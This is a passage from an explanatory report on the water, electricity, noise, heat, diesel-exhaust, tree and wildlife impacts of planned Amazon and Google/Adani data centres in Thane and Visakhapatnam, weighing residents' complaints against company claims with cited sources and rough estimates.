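Air cooling does not settle the dispute over the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies some of Visakhapatnam's drinking water. The Human Rights Forum says that Google's site is 120 metres from the reservoir and within its catchment, the land that drains into it.

The state says the data centre will not draw on the reservoir, and the people who briefed Business Standard said it would release no treated wastewater there. Neither promise addresses the complaint about the catchment. Contractors have been levelling a hillside above the drinking-water reservoir, and rain washes soil off bare slopes. Roads and roofs also stop rain from soaking into the ground and change where it flows, which could affect the seven feeder streams at issue in the tribunal appeal that Thyagarajan reported.

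According to the forum, the site's environmental clearance does not mention the catchment. A study of the catchment would still be useful, because the company could change its drainage, add ponds to trap silt and restore blocked streams. Officials could also test the reservoir for mud after each heavy rain and publish the results. These measures would show whether the damage opponents fear is happening, though they would not satisfy people who think that no data centre belongs beside a reservoir.

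### Can anyone enforce the promise of air cooling?

The companies have a reason to switch to water cooling, because it would lower their electricity bills. Residents in Thane have some protection, because Amazon could not cool 422 MW with drinking water under its approved water supply permit. Amazon said the permit is for 10,000 litres a day, the same amount it expects staff to use.

It is less certain whether Amazon would use treated sewage at Thane. If the city has agreed to supply 12 million litres a day, Amazon might be able to switch to water cooling without asking for more. In July its spokesperson said only that it did not "currently" use water for cooling in India, including at Thane, where it had not yet opened anything. Its fact page goes further and says the site "will not use any water for cooling". Anurag Khilnani, an Amazon Web Services director, said that new data centres in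 India "with different cooling requirements" would use recycled sewage, according to Business Today's *AWS plans treated sewage water for cooling at future India data centres*. These might include a later expansion at Thane.

In Visakhapatnam, none of the conditions that The News Minute lists for Tarluvada and Rambilli concerns cooling. The declared water figures offer some protection. If a company declared 250,000 litres a day and then used 10 million, it would have misstated an important fact, and the state could cancel its clearance. But someone would have to measure the water use, and officials would be very reluctant to close a working data centre.

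For the first buildings, the equipment may be a better safeguard than the paperwork, because switching between air-cooled chillers and cooling towers in a running data centre would be expensive. Later phases could use either.

Officials could fix this with a short permit condition that bans evaporative cooling, limits daily fresh water use to the declared amount, and requires the companies to publish meter readings. The readings could go in the compliance reports that the Adani companies already have to file every June and December. The condition would cost the companies almost nothing if they intend to keep their promise. Mongabay-India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) noted that in May 2026 India still had no national policy with uniform benchmarks for data centres, so each permit had to set its own limits. Maharashtra's Kakodkar committee could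 recommend such a condition, since it has to study water reuse and alternative cooling, according to Hindustan Times.

### Water used at power stations

An air-cooled data centre can still cause heavy water use at the power stations that supply it. A coal plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates. If such plants supplied all of the Thane data centre's 422 MW, they would evaporate about 20 million litres a day, 160 times what Amazon expects to use on site. The actual amount should be lower, because wind and solar farms use very little water and some coastal plants cool with seawater. Most of this water would come from places far from Thane.

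Air cooling would probably save most of the water that evaporative cooling uses, even after counting the water used to generate the extra electricity it needs. Evaporative cooling uses about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat. If air cooling raised a data centre's electricity use by a fifth, generating the extra electricity would evaporate only about 0.4 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat, even if all the power came from coal.

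Lokesh defended the data centres by saying that a 1 GW thermal power plant uses nearly ten times as much water as a 1 GW data centre. That ratio doesn't match either main type of cooling. A water-cooled data centre uses almost as much water as a coal plant of the same size, and an air-cooled one uses less than a hundredth as much. The comparison also leaves out the data centre's need for electricity. Where a coal plant supplies it, the region's water use includes both the plant and the data centre.

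### What "water positive" means

Amazon says it has become "water positive" in India and that it returned 120 per cent of the water it used there in 2025. The figure compares the water its projects add or save with the water it withdraws for its own offices, warehouses and data centres across the country. It leaves out the water used by the power stations that supply them with electricity, and the projects need not be near the data centres that use the water.

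Some of Amazon's water replenishment projects are in the same region as Thane, including a Rs 10 crore project it is funding in the Vaitarna basin, near reservoirs that supply Mumbai. The company expects this project to replenish 1.3 billion litres a year once it is complete in 2027. That is about 3.6 million litres a day, nearly 30 times what the Thane data centre would use. But the project is designed to help 700 farming families, and more groundwater under their fields would not increase Thane's piped supply. Amazon's projects in Delhi, Hyderabad and Chennai can't help Thane either. Worldwide, its data centre division returned three litres of water for every four it used in 2025, which was short of its target.

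Google's pledge is also company-wide. Alexander Smith, its infrastructure head for the region, told AFP in the interview carried by The New Indian Express that Google would replenish 120 per cent of the fresh water it consumes for purposes other than cooling, "across our operations by 2030". He did not promise to return any particular amount in Visakhapatnam. Replenishing 120 per cent for the three sites would mean returning about 300 million litres a year, or 0.8 million litres a day. Repairing leaks in the city's pipes could save that much where residents would notice it, and Google could commit to doing so before the first phase opens in 2028.

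## Electricity: supply, outages and household bills

At full load, Google's first two sites near Visakhapatnam would draw more electricity than the city uses at its summer peak. Amazon's project in Thane is smaller, and the company can probably keep its promise to stay off the local network. But the data centre and its neighbours would still depend on the same power stations and high-voltage lines. Household bills could rise or fall, depending on what the companies pay for electricity and for the grid that carries it.

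### How much electricity the sites would use

The table shows the maximum power each site could draw and how much electricity it would use in a year at that level. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours.

| Site | Maximum (MW) | A year at full load (TWh) | A year at 70 per cent (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thane | 422 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Tarluvada and Rambilli | 1,626 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 512 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

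The last column is more realistic because operators fill a data centre with computers gradually, keep some capacity spare for busy hours and breakdowns, and need less cooling on mild days. A brokerage report, PL India's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assumes 70 per cent utilisation for Indian data centres.

Visakhapatnam's electricity demand peaks at around 1,500 MW in summer, according to People's Democracy (2026), the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), which has supported the protests. At their maximum, the three Google sites together would draw over 40 per cent more than that.

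Yo! Vizag's *Andhra Pradesh govt allocates 480 acres for Adani-Google AI data centre* equated a 1 GW data centre with half of Mumbai's annual electricity use. By that rough measure, the Thane data centre at full load would use about a fifth as much as Mumbai. All of Amazon's Mumbai data centres together used 624,518 megawatt-hours in 2023, according to leaked records described by Sushmita (2025) in *‘Dirty Energy Empire’*. Even at 70 per cent load, the Thane data centre alone would use four times as much.

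Data centres still use a small share of India's electricity, about 0.5 per cent in 2024 according to *Scaling India’s Data Centre Ecosystem* (Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues, 2026). But Shalu Agarwal, of the research institute CEEW, told Mongabay-India that the pressure on a local grid can become concerning, depending on where the data centres are.

The 422 MW appears to be the Thane data centre's total load, because The Indian Express, citing the environmental impact assessment, reported that the whole facility would "collectively consume" that much. The computers' share depends on the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to its computers' use. Amazon's Mumbai data centres averaged 1.40 in 2025, down from 1.44 in 2023, according to AWS's *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). At 1.40, about 300 MW would run the computers in Thane and 120 MW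 would go on cooling, electrical losses and everything else. The computers' share would be smaller on the hottest afternoons, since 1.40 is a yearly average. If Amazon lowered the ratio to 1.3, the facility would need about 30 MW less to run the same computers.

### Why Google's one gigawatt became 1,626 MW

The 1,626 MW declared for Tarluvada and Rambilli alone is well above the 1 GW that Google advertised for its whole hub, probably because Google counts only the computers. Andhra Pradesh's transmission company, APTRANSCO, expects 16 data centre projects around Visakhapatnam to need nearly 15 GW by 2036–37, including 9.1 GW for computing, according to *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Srikanth, 2026). The total is about 1.65 times the computing load. At that ratio, 1 GW of computing would need 1,650 MW in total, very close to the declared figure.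 APTRANSCO's ratio is well above Amazon's 1.40, perhaps because it includes a reserve.

The Adani companies proposed 1 GW at each of two sites, and the third site adds 512 MW. Rajshekhar (2026), in *How Should India Power Its Data Centres?*, treats the combined 2.5 GW as computing capacity. If that is correct, the three sites would need more than 4 GW by APTRANSCO's ratio, about twice what the companies have declared.

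The backup generators at the first two sites add up to 971.5 MW, according to The News Minute, which is 60 per cent of the declared requirement of 1,626 MW. Either part of the load would have no backup, or the companies expect to draw much less than the declared amount at first. They could clarify this by publishing the computing load and the total load for each phase.

### What Amazon's substation would protect

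Power stations generate Thane's electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the state, and a local network of cables and transformers distributes it to each building. Amazon says its data centre will connect to the transmission grid through its own substation and take nothing from the local network. There is little reason to doubt this, since a 422 MW site would need a high-voltage connection anyway. The data centre therefore shouldn't overload the transformers that serve nearby homes.

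The environmental impact assessment names the state distribution company, MSEDCL, as the supplier. This is probably compatible with a high-voltage connection, because MSEDCL sells electricity as well as running local wires, and a large customer can buy from it through such a connection. MSEDCL also supplies homes in Thane, so it would have to find up to 422 MW more without leaving its existing customers short.

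Dayanand Nene, who leads the protests, told The Indian Express that Thane already has frequent power cuts in summer and that the data centre would make them worse. He could be right, depending on what causes the cuts. The data centre would make almost no difference to cuts caused by worn-out cables or overloaded transformers in the neighbourhood. But if there is too little generation, or the transmission lines into the area are full, a large new load could make the cuts longer or more frequent. Residents would learn more if MSEDCL published the causes of last summer's cuts in Balkum and Majiwada than if it gave another assurance about the substation.

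The state electricity regulator has also approved a substation at Ambernath, in the same district, for nearly 3,000 MW of future demand from Lodha's data centre park at Palava, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra Approves Transmission For Rs 1.3 tn Data Centre Park*. That is about seven times the load of Amazon's Thane site, so planning for Amazon alone would miss most of the new demand. Mercom India's *MERC Approves 400/220 kV Transmission Project to Support Data Center Load* reported a completion date of 2027. Residents told NDTV that Amazon had not settled their questions about how much power its site will need once the second phase is running. The 422 MW figure for the whole facility probably includes that phase.

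### The risk of blackouts

The Central Electricity Authority, which advises the national government, has told states with many data centres, including Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh, to "enhance resource adequacy", according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts, central electricity body warns states* (2026). This means that states should forecast the demand from data centres and arrange enough generation and lines to meet it. This planning advice is much milder than the article's headline, which warns of blackouts.

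Still, the people who run the networks see a risk. Jitesh Patil, who heads a distribution company in neighbouring Telangana, told ThePrint that data centres can suddenly draw half a gigawatt. Without adequate lines, he said, the voltage could swing and trip parts of the grid. A dedicated substation would not protect other customers, because the disturbance would travel through the shared transmission grid. Pridhvitej Immadi, who heads the company that supplies Visakhapatnam, said it had been asked to prepare for a possible outage, although Andhra Pradesh has enough power to supply customers for 23 hours and 40 minutes a day.

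The authority's plan, released in March 2026, allowed for about 13.6 GW of data centre demand by 2032. By July the Ministry of Power had nearly doubled the forecast, to 26.3 GW, according to Energetica India's *India’s AI Data Centre Boom Set to Add 26.3 GW Load* (2026). Much of that demand may never appear. The ministry based its forecast on projects submitted to the states, and an executive at an AI company told Rajshekhar that firms announce 100 MW but build only 10 MW until there is demand for more.

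India also has a good record of building power stations and lines. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers the country better placed for data centres than much of South and Southeast Asia, according to Financial Express' *Google Andhra discom bid may herald mega-scale power networks*. India had about 520 GW of generating capacity in January 2026, and Rajshekhar found that many solar and coal plants had too few buyers for their power.

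Supplying enough power at night is harder. Solar has made up two-thirds of the capacity India has added since 2019, while air conditioning has pushed up demand after dark, according to the IEA's *India’s electricity demand grows at night* (2026). A data centre needs almost as much power at midnight as at noon. On nights during a heatwave, it would compete with bedroom air conditioners for electricity that solar panels can't provide without batteries.

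### Who would pay

A data centre can lower other customers' bills if it pays more than it costs to serve. The surplus helps to cover the distribution company's fixed costs, such as staff, lines and payments that keep power stations available. Indian tariffs increase this benefit, because businesses generally pay higher rates that subsidise homes and farms.

At 70 per cent load, the Thane data centre would buy about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. For each rupee per kilowatt-hour it paid above the cost of supplying it, MSEDCL would gain about Rs 260 crore a year towards its other costs. If the price were a rupee below the cost of supply, other customers or taxpayers would have to cover the same amount.

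Maharashtra has given up some of this possible gain. Its 2023 IT policy offers power at industrial rates and a waiver of electricity charges for 10 to 15 years, according to Organiser's *Maharashtra* (2023). The waiver appears to cover electricity duty, a state tax that is the subject of a notification issued by the Government of Maharashtra (2026) on 22 June. Waiving the tax reduces state revenue but does not directly raise other customers' bills.

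Bills can go up if the distribution company has to buy expensive power at peak hours, or if the state builds lines that data centres don't use. Andhra Pradesh is deliberately taking the second risk. Srikanth reported that its "Infrastructure First" approach adds transmission capacity before the demand arrives, with a network for more than 15 GW of data centres by 2034. About a seventh of that has been declared for Google's three sites. If most of the other projects never open, the remaining users may have to pay for idle lines. Power Line's *Powering the AI Era* (2025) described the same danger of "stranded assets" abroad.

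Andhra Pradesh has also let Google act as its own electricity distributor. According to Sharma (2026), in *BT Explainer*, the licence is open to data centre developers whose connected load in the state totals at least 300 MW across one or more sites. The holder can buy electricity from any lawful source but can supply only its own data centres.

The Indian Express' *How Andhra plans to power AI ambitions* sets out several protections for other customers. The licence holder must pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and the approved charges for using transmission lines. The local distribution company doesn't have to buy power or build a network for the licence holder. Only new data centres qualify, so distribution companies can't lose existing customers this way.

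But the licence also exempts the data centre from the surcharges that large customers normally pay when they buy power elsewhere, including one that helps subsidise homes and farms. At 70 per cent load, Tarluvada and Rambilli would use about 10 billion units a year, so each rupee of surcharge per unit would have raised about Rs 1,000 crore a year. E. A. S. Sarma, the former power secretary, is right that the state's distribution companies will miss out on this revenue, though they were not already receiving it.

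The Ken's podcast *Daybreak* goes further and argues that when large consumers leave the grid, everyone else pays more. This argument reasonably describes an existing factory that leaves, but it fits Google less well because Google's data centres are new and, according to Basis Point Insight's *Andhra's Data Centre Policy*, will keep using APTRANSCO's network. The argument would be stronger if the state used similar licences to let existing customers leave.

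A licence holder that wants standby power from the local distribution company must sign an agreement with it and pay charges set by the regulator. Keeping hundreds of megawatts available for a customer that rarely uses them is expensive. If the charges are too low, households will pay part of the cost of Google's backup power.

Rajshekhar also reports that the state offered Google and Reliance a discount of one rupee per unit for 15 years, worth up to Rs 3,114 crore to Reliance. A 1 GW data centre at full load would receive that much in under four years, so the discount is probably capped, or the estimate assumes much lower use. It is unclear how the discount would work for a company that buys its own power.

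Ireland's data centres now use 22 per cent of the country's electricity, and they added an average of €360 to household bills between 2015 and 2023, according to Guardian figures cited by Rajshekhar. That is about €40 a year. India's data centres use a far smaller share. Indian regulators also generally set tariffs for a whole distribution company, so any increase caused by the Thane data centre would be spread over MSEDCL's customers across most of Maharashtra. The Indian evidence so far consists of forecasts and warnings, with no measured rise in household bills.

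### What "essential services" means

Thane residents feared that Amazon would come first in a shortage because data centres have essential-service status. That status comes from Maharashtra's 2023 IT policy, which designates IT services as essential and brings data centres under the Essential Services Maintenance Act, according to India Briefing's *Maharashtra’s IT ITES Policy 2023*. The policy separately gives the industry "continuous industry status", which lets it operate day and night throughout the year.

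Laws of this kind are mainly about workers, because they let a government ban strikes in services it considers essential. The published copy of the Government of Maharashtra's *The Maharashtra Essential Services Maintenance Act, 2023* (2023) has just two keywords, "Essential Service" and "Strike". A workers' group objected to the policy on these grounds in AIFAP's *Revised IT and ITeS policy is a big attack*, complaining about shift work, weekends and national holidays. It did not mention water or power cuts as a benefit for the companies.

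Gujarat also classed data centres as an essential service in February 2026 because they support government services, banks, health care and communications, according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat Govt notifies Data Centres as ‘Essential Service’* (2026). That explains why a state might want to prevent a strike at a data centre, but it doesn't entitle the operator to a neighbourhood's water.

So the residents probably misunderstood the label, but their fear is still reasonable, because a state can grant priority in other ways. Rajshekhar reported that Telangana has promised to exempt data centres from load-shedding, the planned power cuts that distribution companies use in a shortage. When one large user is exempt, the others face larger cuts.

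Amazon might escape such cuts in Thane even without special legal status, because distribution companies usually shed load by switching off local lines in turn, and the data centre will not be on one. Lodha Luxuria, the housing complex next door, could lose power while the data centre kept running. MSEDCL and the state's grid operator could clarify this by publishing the order in which they would cut customers off, and whether Amazon would have to reduce its load. If so, Amazon might have to run its diesel generators, which the neighbours also dislike.

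### Wind, solar and Mumbai's coal

At 70 per cent load, the Thane data centre would use 2.6 TWh a year, compared with the 4 TWh a year that Amazon attributes to its 53 wind and solar projects in India. The planned data centre near Taloja would use another 2.9 TWh at the same load, so Amazon will need more projects to match its growing use.

Amazon's figures for its existing clean-energy projects in India are a little hard to reconcile. AWS says Amazon has bought 1.1 GW of clean energy there, and in November 2025 an Amazon spokeswoman said the projects could generate 4 TWh a year "once operational", so some may have been unfinished then. To generate that much, 1.1 GW of projects would have to run at an average of 42 per cent of capacity, more than most Indian wind and solar farms achieve. Perhaps the 1.1 GW leaves out some of the projects.

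Matching a year's electricity use with clean power is also different from running on clean power every hour. One of Amazon's projects is a wind farm at Solapur, in Maharashtra, but others are in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. On a still night, the data centre in Thane would use whatever power was on the local grid, including power from coal.

Google's plans are even less specific. According to People's Democracy, state ministers said $2 billion of a $6 billion investment would go to renewable energy and related infrastructure, and sources linked to Adani promised 100 per cent renewable power. The paper found no public details. Gutta Rohith, of the Human Rights Forum, asked Mongabay-India what share would be renewable and how it would reach the site. He also asked about land, which is a reasonable concern because the head of a data centre company told Rajshekhar that running 1 GW on solar alone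 would take about 5 GW of panels, plus storage.

Andhra Pradesh's licence requires only 51 per cent renewable electricity. If the three Google sites ran at 70 per cent load and just met that rule, they could take about 6.4 TWh a year from coal or other non-renewable sources. Renewable energy developers told Tripathi and colleagues that about 80 per cent was feasible by combining batteries with wind and solar farms in different regions. The developers would profit from a higher target, but Ireland already requires 80 per cent. Maharashtra has cut its requirement for data centres to 51 per cent, Rajshekhar reported.

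In Mumbai, growing demand has already kept coal plants open. Tata's coal power station in the Mahul district and one run by Adani north of the city were due to close in 2024. The authorities reversed the decision to close them in late 2023, after Tata argued that demand was rising too quickly, and extended the life of Tata's plant by at least five years. Sushmita found that data centres were the biggest factor Tata cited. Adani said data centres would account for "most" of the new demand it expected.

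Both power companies had an interest in keeping their plants, so their forecasts don't prove that data centres were the main reason the plants stayed open. Amazon denied causing Mumbai's "emission challenges". Its data centres there drew about 71 MW on average in 2023, too little to keep two large power stations open. But the power companies based their argument on future demand, and the Thane data centre would add about 300 MW at 70 per cent load. If Amazon opens it in 2027, as Baxtel expects, Tata's coal plant will probably still be running.

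## Noise, heat, diesel exhaust, trees and wildlife

Amazon's data centre in Thane will probably warm the air around it a little, although the company says it won't. The noise is harder to judge because neither Amazon nor Google has said how many decibels would reach the nearest homes. The diesel generators are mainly a worry in a long power failure, when all of them could run at once. Some damage is already visible in Visakhapatnam, where contractors are clearing trees and cutting into a hill near a wildlife sanctuary.

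### The noise of an ordinary night

Most of a data centre's everyday noise comes from its cooling system, mainly the compressors and large fans. Transformers add a steady hum, at 100 hertz on India's grid. The generators are the loudest machines, but they are usually off.

Anuradha Rode, the secretary of the neighbouring Lodha Luxuria complex, told The Indian Express that she was worried about the "constant buzzing sound" of normal operation and about the generators in a power cut. According to Senjo, five schools and three hospitals are within a kilometre of the site.

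Amazon promises to obey India's Noise Pollution (Regulation and Control) Rules of 2000. The rules set average limits in decibels, which depend on the kind of area:

| Area | Day, 6 am to 10 pm | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 75 | 70 |
| Commercial | 65 | 55 |
| Residential | 55 | 45 |
| Silence zone, which a state can declare within 100 metres of hospitals, schools and courts | 50 | 40 |

Amazon does not say which of these limits it means. A chemical factory once stood on the land, and if officials still treated it as industrial, the data centre would be allowed to make up to 70 decibels of noise at night. The limit for the bedrooms across the wall should be 45. Amazon could remove the doubt by promising to keep noise at the nearest bedroom window to 45 decibels or less.

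Even a data centre that kept to the residential noise limit could annoy people. The rules use a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sounds, because the ear is less sensitive to them. On that scale, a 100-hertz hum of 64 decibels counts as only 45. Walls and closed windows also block low-pitched sounds less well than high-pitched ones, so the hum can become more noticeable indoors, where traffic no longer masks it.

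Averaging also understates short bursts of noise. Half an hour at 70 decibels in an otherwise silent day averages almost exactly 55, the daytime limit for a residential area. A generator test could therefore interrupt every lesson in a nearby school and still be legal.

Residents told Reuters that they feared the noise would harm children and the elderly, according to Arab News' *Modi wants India to power the AI age. Residents are pushing back*. Hindustan Times' *Amazon is building a data centre* says that research is limited, but reports that people living near data centres elsewhere blame a continuous low hum for anxiety and poor sleep. These complaints do not include measurements of how much noise each person heard.

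The better evidence on noise and sleep comes from traffic. In 2018 the World Health Organization's European office recommended keeping night-time road noise outside homes below 45 decibels, because louder traffic is associated with disturbed sleep. India's night limit for residential areas is the same, so the residents' fears would be reasonable if the data centre exceeded it. The effect of a steady hum just below the limit is less clear, because traffic noise usually dies down at night and a data centre's doesn't.

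Amazon says it will use sound-dampening materials and insulation, place its equipment carefully, and add enclosures and mufflers "where needed". Google has also promised sound-dampening measures in Visakhapatnam. All of these can work, but residents can't check whether they do without a noise level to compare against. Noise should be measured at night, both before and after a data centre opens, with low frequencies measured separately.

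### 193 generators at once

Decibels are logarithmic, so two equal machines are only 3 decibels louder than one, and ten are 10 decibels louder. If all 193 of Amazon's generators were equally far from a listener, together they would be 10 × log₁₀(193), or about 23 decibels, louder than one. People generally hear a 10-decibel increase as a doubling of loudness, so the 193 would sound about five times as loud as one.

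If the noise from one generator were 40 decibels at a flat, the noise from 193 at the same distance would be 63 decibels, far above the residential night limit. The generators would actually stand at different distances, and the nearest ones would make most of the noise at any one flat. Indian standards require enclosures that cut the noise of generators this large by at least 25 decibels. With these enclosures, all 193 together would be about as loud as one without an enclosure.

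Amazon plans to test its 193 generators at midday. Each test may be brief, but if Amazon ran each generator for half an hour a month, one at a time, one would be running for more than three hours a day on average. Testing them in groups would take less time but make more noise. A published timetable would help neighbours, especially the schools.

A long outage would be much worse, because all the generators would run together, possibly at night. Thane's ordinary summer power cuts shouldn't trigger them if the causes are in the local network, since Amazon will connect directly to the high-voltage grid. The generators would start if that grid failed, which is rare but is the reason data centres have them. A grid failure on 12 October 2020 cut off power to much of Mumbai and Thane for hours.

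### Diesel exhaust

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which irritate the lungs and are especially bad for people with asthma. A large generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel for each kilowatt-hour, so in an outage the Thane data centre would burn about 105,000 litres an hour at full load.

A monthly half-hour test of every generator at full power would burn as much fuel as a half-hour outage. But the exhaust from tests would be spread over weeks and released in the middle of the day, when warm air usually carries it upwards. In a night-time outage, the exhaust of all the generators could drift towards the flats at once. A yearly average would not show this difference, so a proper study has to model the worst hour of an outage separately from the tests.

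Thane's environmental impact assessment (EIA) lists the 193 generators, but Amazon's public page on the project gives no exhaust levels for them. Amazon has commissioned separate studies of generator emissions for other sites. AECOM's *Thorney Lane Data Centre Emergency Back-up Generation Facility Air Quality Assessment* (2026) covers a British site. Arup's *Air Emissions Impact Assessment* (2025) supports a licence application in Ireland for a data centre building with 14 critical emergency generators and one for the building's own services. Amazon could publish the equivalent results for Thane, where it plans about thirteen times as many generators.

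Google's sites at Tarluvada and Rambilli will have even more generators and did not need an EIA. South First's *HRF seeks suspension of clearances for Adani data centres in Andhra Pradesh* (2026) reports about 354 generators with a total capacity of 971.5 MW, and 2,520 kilolitres of diesel stored on site. The diesel would last about ten hours at full power. The Human Rights Forum complained that the state had not properly examined the exhaust, and wanted independent checks on whether the companies were following hazardous materials rules.

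The forum is right to ask for this. Fewer people live near Tarluvada than near Amazon's site, so fewer would breathe the exhaust, but the villagers have no upper-floor flats to retreat to and no study to consult. If the companies divide the diesel evenly, each site would also hold a million litres or more, a fire and spill risk that a block of flats does not have. Yet the state cleared both projects under the rules for buildings.

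### How much warmer the neighbours would be

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. In Thane, 422 MW spread over 54 acres would be about 1,900 watts of heat per square metre, roughly twice as strong as the midday sun, and it would continue at night. Rode told The Indian Express that this would "significantly increase" temperatures in the area.

The number alone is not enough to work out how warm the neighbouring flats would get. The sun heats the whole city, while the data centre would heat only the air passing over its own site, which then moves on and mixes with cooler air around and above it.

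The amount of warming depends on how high the heat mixes into the air. For a rough calculation, take a square site of 54 acres, which is about 470 metres wide. Suppose a light wind of 3 metres a second crosses it, and the heat spreads evenly through the lowest 100 metres of air. About 140,000 cubic metres of air would cross the site every second, and 422 MW of heat would warm that air by about 2.5°C. If the heat spread through 300 metres, the warming would be less than 1°C. A stronger wind or a data centre running below full load would reduce it further.

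Researchers at Arizona State University measured how much four data centres in and near Phoenix, ranging from 36 MW to 169 MW, warmed the surrounding air. Like Amazon's planned data centre, these mainly use air for cooling. From June to October 2025, the researchers drove cars fitted with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of the sites at the same time. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and at most 2.2°C warmer. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter.

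The Thane data centre would have two and a half times the capacity of the largest one in the study. Warming also depends on the layout and the weather, so it may not rise in proportion to capacity, and Thane's humid coast is very different from the Phoenix desert. Some of the temperature difference in Phoenix may also have come from hot roofs and car parks, though people downwind would feel that heat too. The study covered only four sites, and David Sailor, who led it, plans more measurements.

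Still, this is much better evidence than Amazon has offered. The company says the heat will dissipate "without affecting the air temperature in nearby communities". That is hard to believe after the Phoenix study, given that the data centre backs onto 3,000 flats. Saying that the effect will usually be small would be more defensible, but Amazon would need a model of the site to support even that.

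Dayanand Nene, who leads the protests, exaggerates in the other direction. In his letter to the chief minister, quoted by Free Press Journal, he warned of a permanent urban heat island and spoke for "lakhs of citizens", meaning hundreds of thousands. If Thane is like Phoenix, the warming would be strongest within a few hundred metres of the data centre, so it would matter a great deal to residents of Lodha Luxuria but very little to people across the city.

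Sailor says that a temperature rise of even 1°F, about half a degree Celsius, is enough to make whole neighbourhoods use more air conditioning, which releases more heat outdoors. Home air conditioners already warm Phoenix by about 1°C at night, according to modelling mentioned in Gizmodo's *Data Centers Can Make Neighborhoods Up to 4 Degrees Hotter, Study Finds*. Mumbai also retains heat after sunset, according to India Water Portal's *Mumbai’s nights are getting hotter*. A data centre would add to that heat at the worst time, because air near the ground usually mixes less at night.

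The upper floors of the towers next to the Thane site may get more of the heat than the street does. The data centre could be up to 42 metres high, about as tall as a 14-storey block of flats. If its chillers are on the roof, they would release hot air at or above that height, near the windows of the taller towers. The cars in Phoenix measured only air near the ground, so they could have missed this effect.

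### The claim of 9 degrees

A much higher estimate comes from satellite data. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) found that the land surface around AI data centres became 2°C hotter on average after they started operating. Fortune (2026) reported that the study covered more than 6,000 data centres, and that the warming was up to 9°C in some cases and extended about 10 kilometres.

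These results are a poor guide to Thane because satellites measure the temperature of roofs, roads and soil, which can be many degrees hotter than the air people breathe. Replacing a field with a large roof heats the surface even if no computers are running inside. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) states the general objection in its title.

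The computers also give off far too little heat to explain an effect that reaches 10 kilometres. Spread over a circle of that radius, 100 MW is about 0.3 watts per square metre, less than a five-hundredth of the average sunlight in a place like Mumbai. The Uptime Institute (2026) also argues that waste heat could not have caused the sudden rises in the study, partly because operators start up data centres gradually. The institute works for the industry, but it is right on this point. It accepts that people living close to a data centre may notice the heat.

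Residents have asked for a study of the heat reaching their homes, and the Phoenix method would be a cheap way to start. Thane's municipal corporation could put sensors on several sides of the site now and leave them there after the data centre opens. Without a year of readings from before the opening, it would be hard to tell how much of the heat came from Amazon. If a model showed hot air blowing towards the flats, Amazon could still move some of the chillers. The Arizona researchers also suggest belts of trees as a buffer.

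### Trees in Thane

Amazon's permit from the municipal corporation allows it to fell 239 trees and replant 77. The company must plant 2,209 new ones, and says it has already done so on the site. On 27 May 2026 it sent the corporation a report with the location of each tree, and an outside firm is to check their health every six months.

That is about nine new trees for each one felled. A 2021 change to Maharashtra's tree law requires developers to plant one tree for each year of a felled tree's age. If the city followed that rule here, the average felled tree was about nine years old and had probably grown after the chemical factory closed. Even if they were young, these trees were the greenery that people looked out on.

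The dispute over whether workers felled more trees than the permit allowed should be one of the easiest to settle, because the corporation could compare the permit with satellite images and the stumps on the ground.

In the longer term, it is unclear whether the new trees will survive and grow. Even if a third of the 54 acres stayed free of buildings and roads, each new or replanted tree would have only about 32 square metres, which is too little for a large spreading tree. The saplings will also give less shade for years than the trees they replaced. Amazon should publish the six-monthly health checks, because a count taken on planting day doesn't show how many trees survive or how well they grow.

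Amazon is also paying for 375,000 mangroves along Thane Creek and for the protection of flamingo habitat there. This could do more for wildlife than any planting on the site, but it won't shade or cool the flats in Balkum.

### The hillside and the sanctuary

When Reuters visited Google's site in Visakhapatnam on 3 August, earthmovers were at work and a hillside above the site had been stripped and cut into steps, The Straits Times reported. Neither that report nor the one in The News Minute on the tree clearing at Mudasarlova in May gives the number of trees cleared. The state required trees to be planted along approach roads at Tarluvada and Rambilli, but these would be a poor substitute for a hillside forest because roadside rows give animals little cover.

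Leopards and pangolins live in the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, which is 860 metres from the Mudasarlova site according to the High Court petition. The petition says that heavy construction and noise will affect the sanctuary. The state answers that the site is farther away than the law requires, but that does not show how the animals will react.

Noise from the earthmovers is probably a modest problem inside the sanctuary. An excavator that makes 85 decibels at 15 metres would make about 50 at 860 metres over open ground, and a hill in between would reduce it further. Many machines together, or blasting, would be louder. The steady noise of a working data centre could matter more in the long run, because it would continue through the night, when both species are most active.

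The greater danger is to animals that use the land outside the boundary. Leopards can live close to people, and dozens live in the national park between Mumbai and Thane. If the data centre blocks their usual routes, they may cross roads and villages instead, endangering themselves and the people they meet. Pangolins are slower and shelter in burrows, so an earthmover can destroy their shelter along with the ants and termites they eat. Bright security lights could also keep them away from ground that remains intact.

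All of this depends on whether leopards and pangolins use the hillside. Neither the distance to the sanctuary given in the petition nor the state's reply shows whether they do. A few months of camera trapping and searching for burrows would have given a fair idea before the clearing began, and still could for the land around the site and the hills that contractors have not yet cut. Google says it has independent ecological assessments done before its projects begin, so it may already know some of this. If the assessment found leopards or pangolins there, the company could leave a strip of forest for them to move through, shield its lights and stop noisy work at night.

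## Land, public subsidies and jobs

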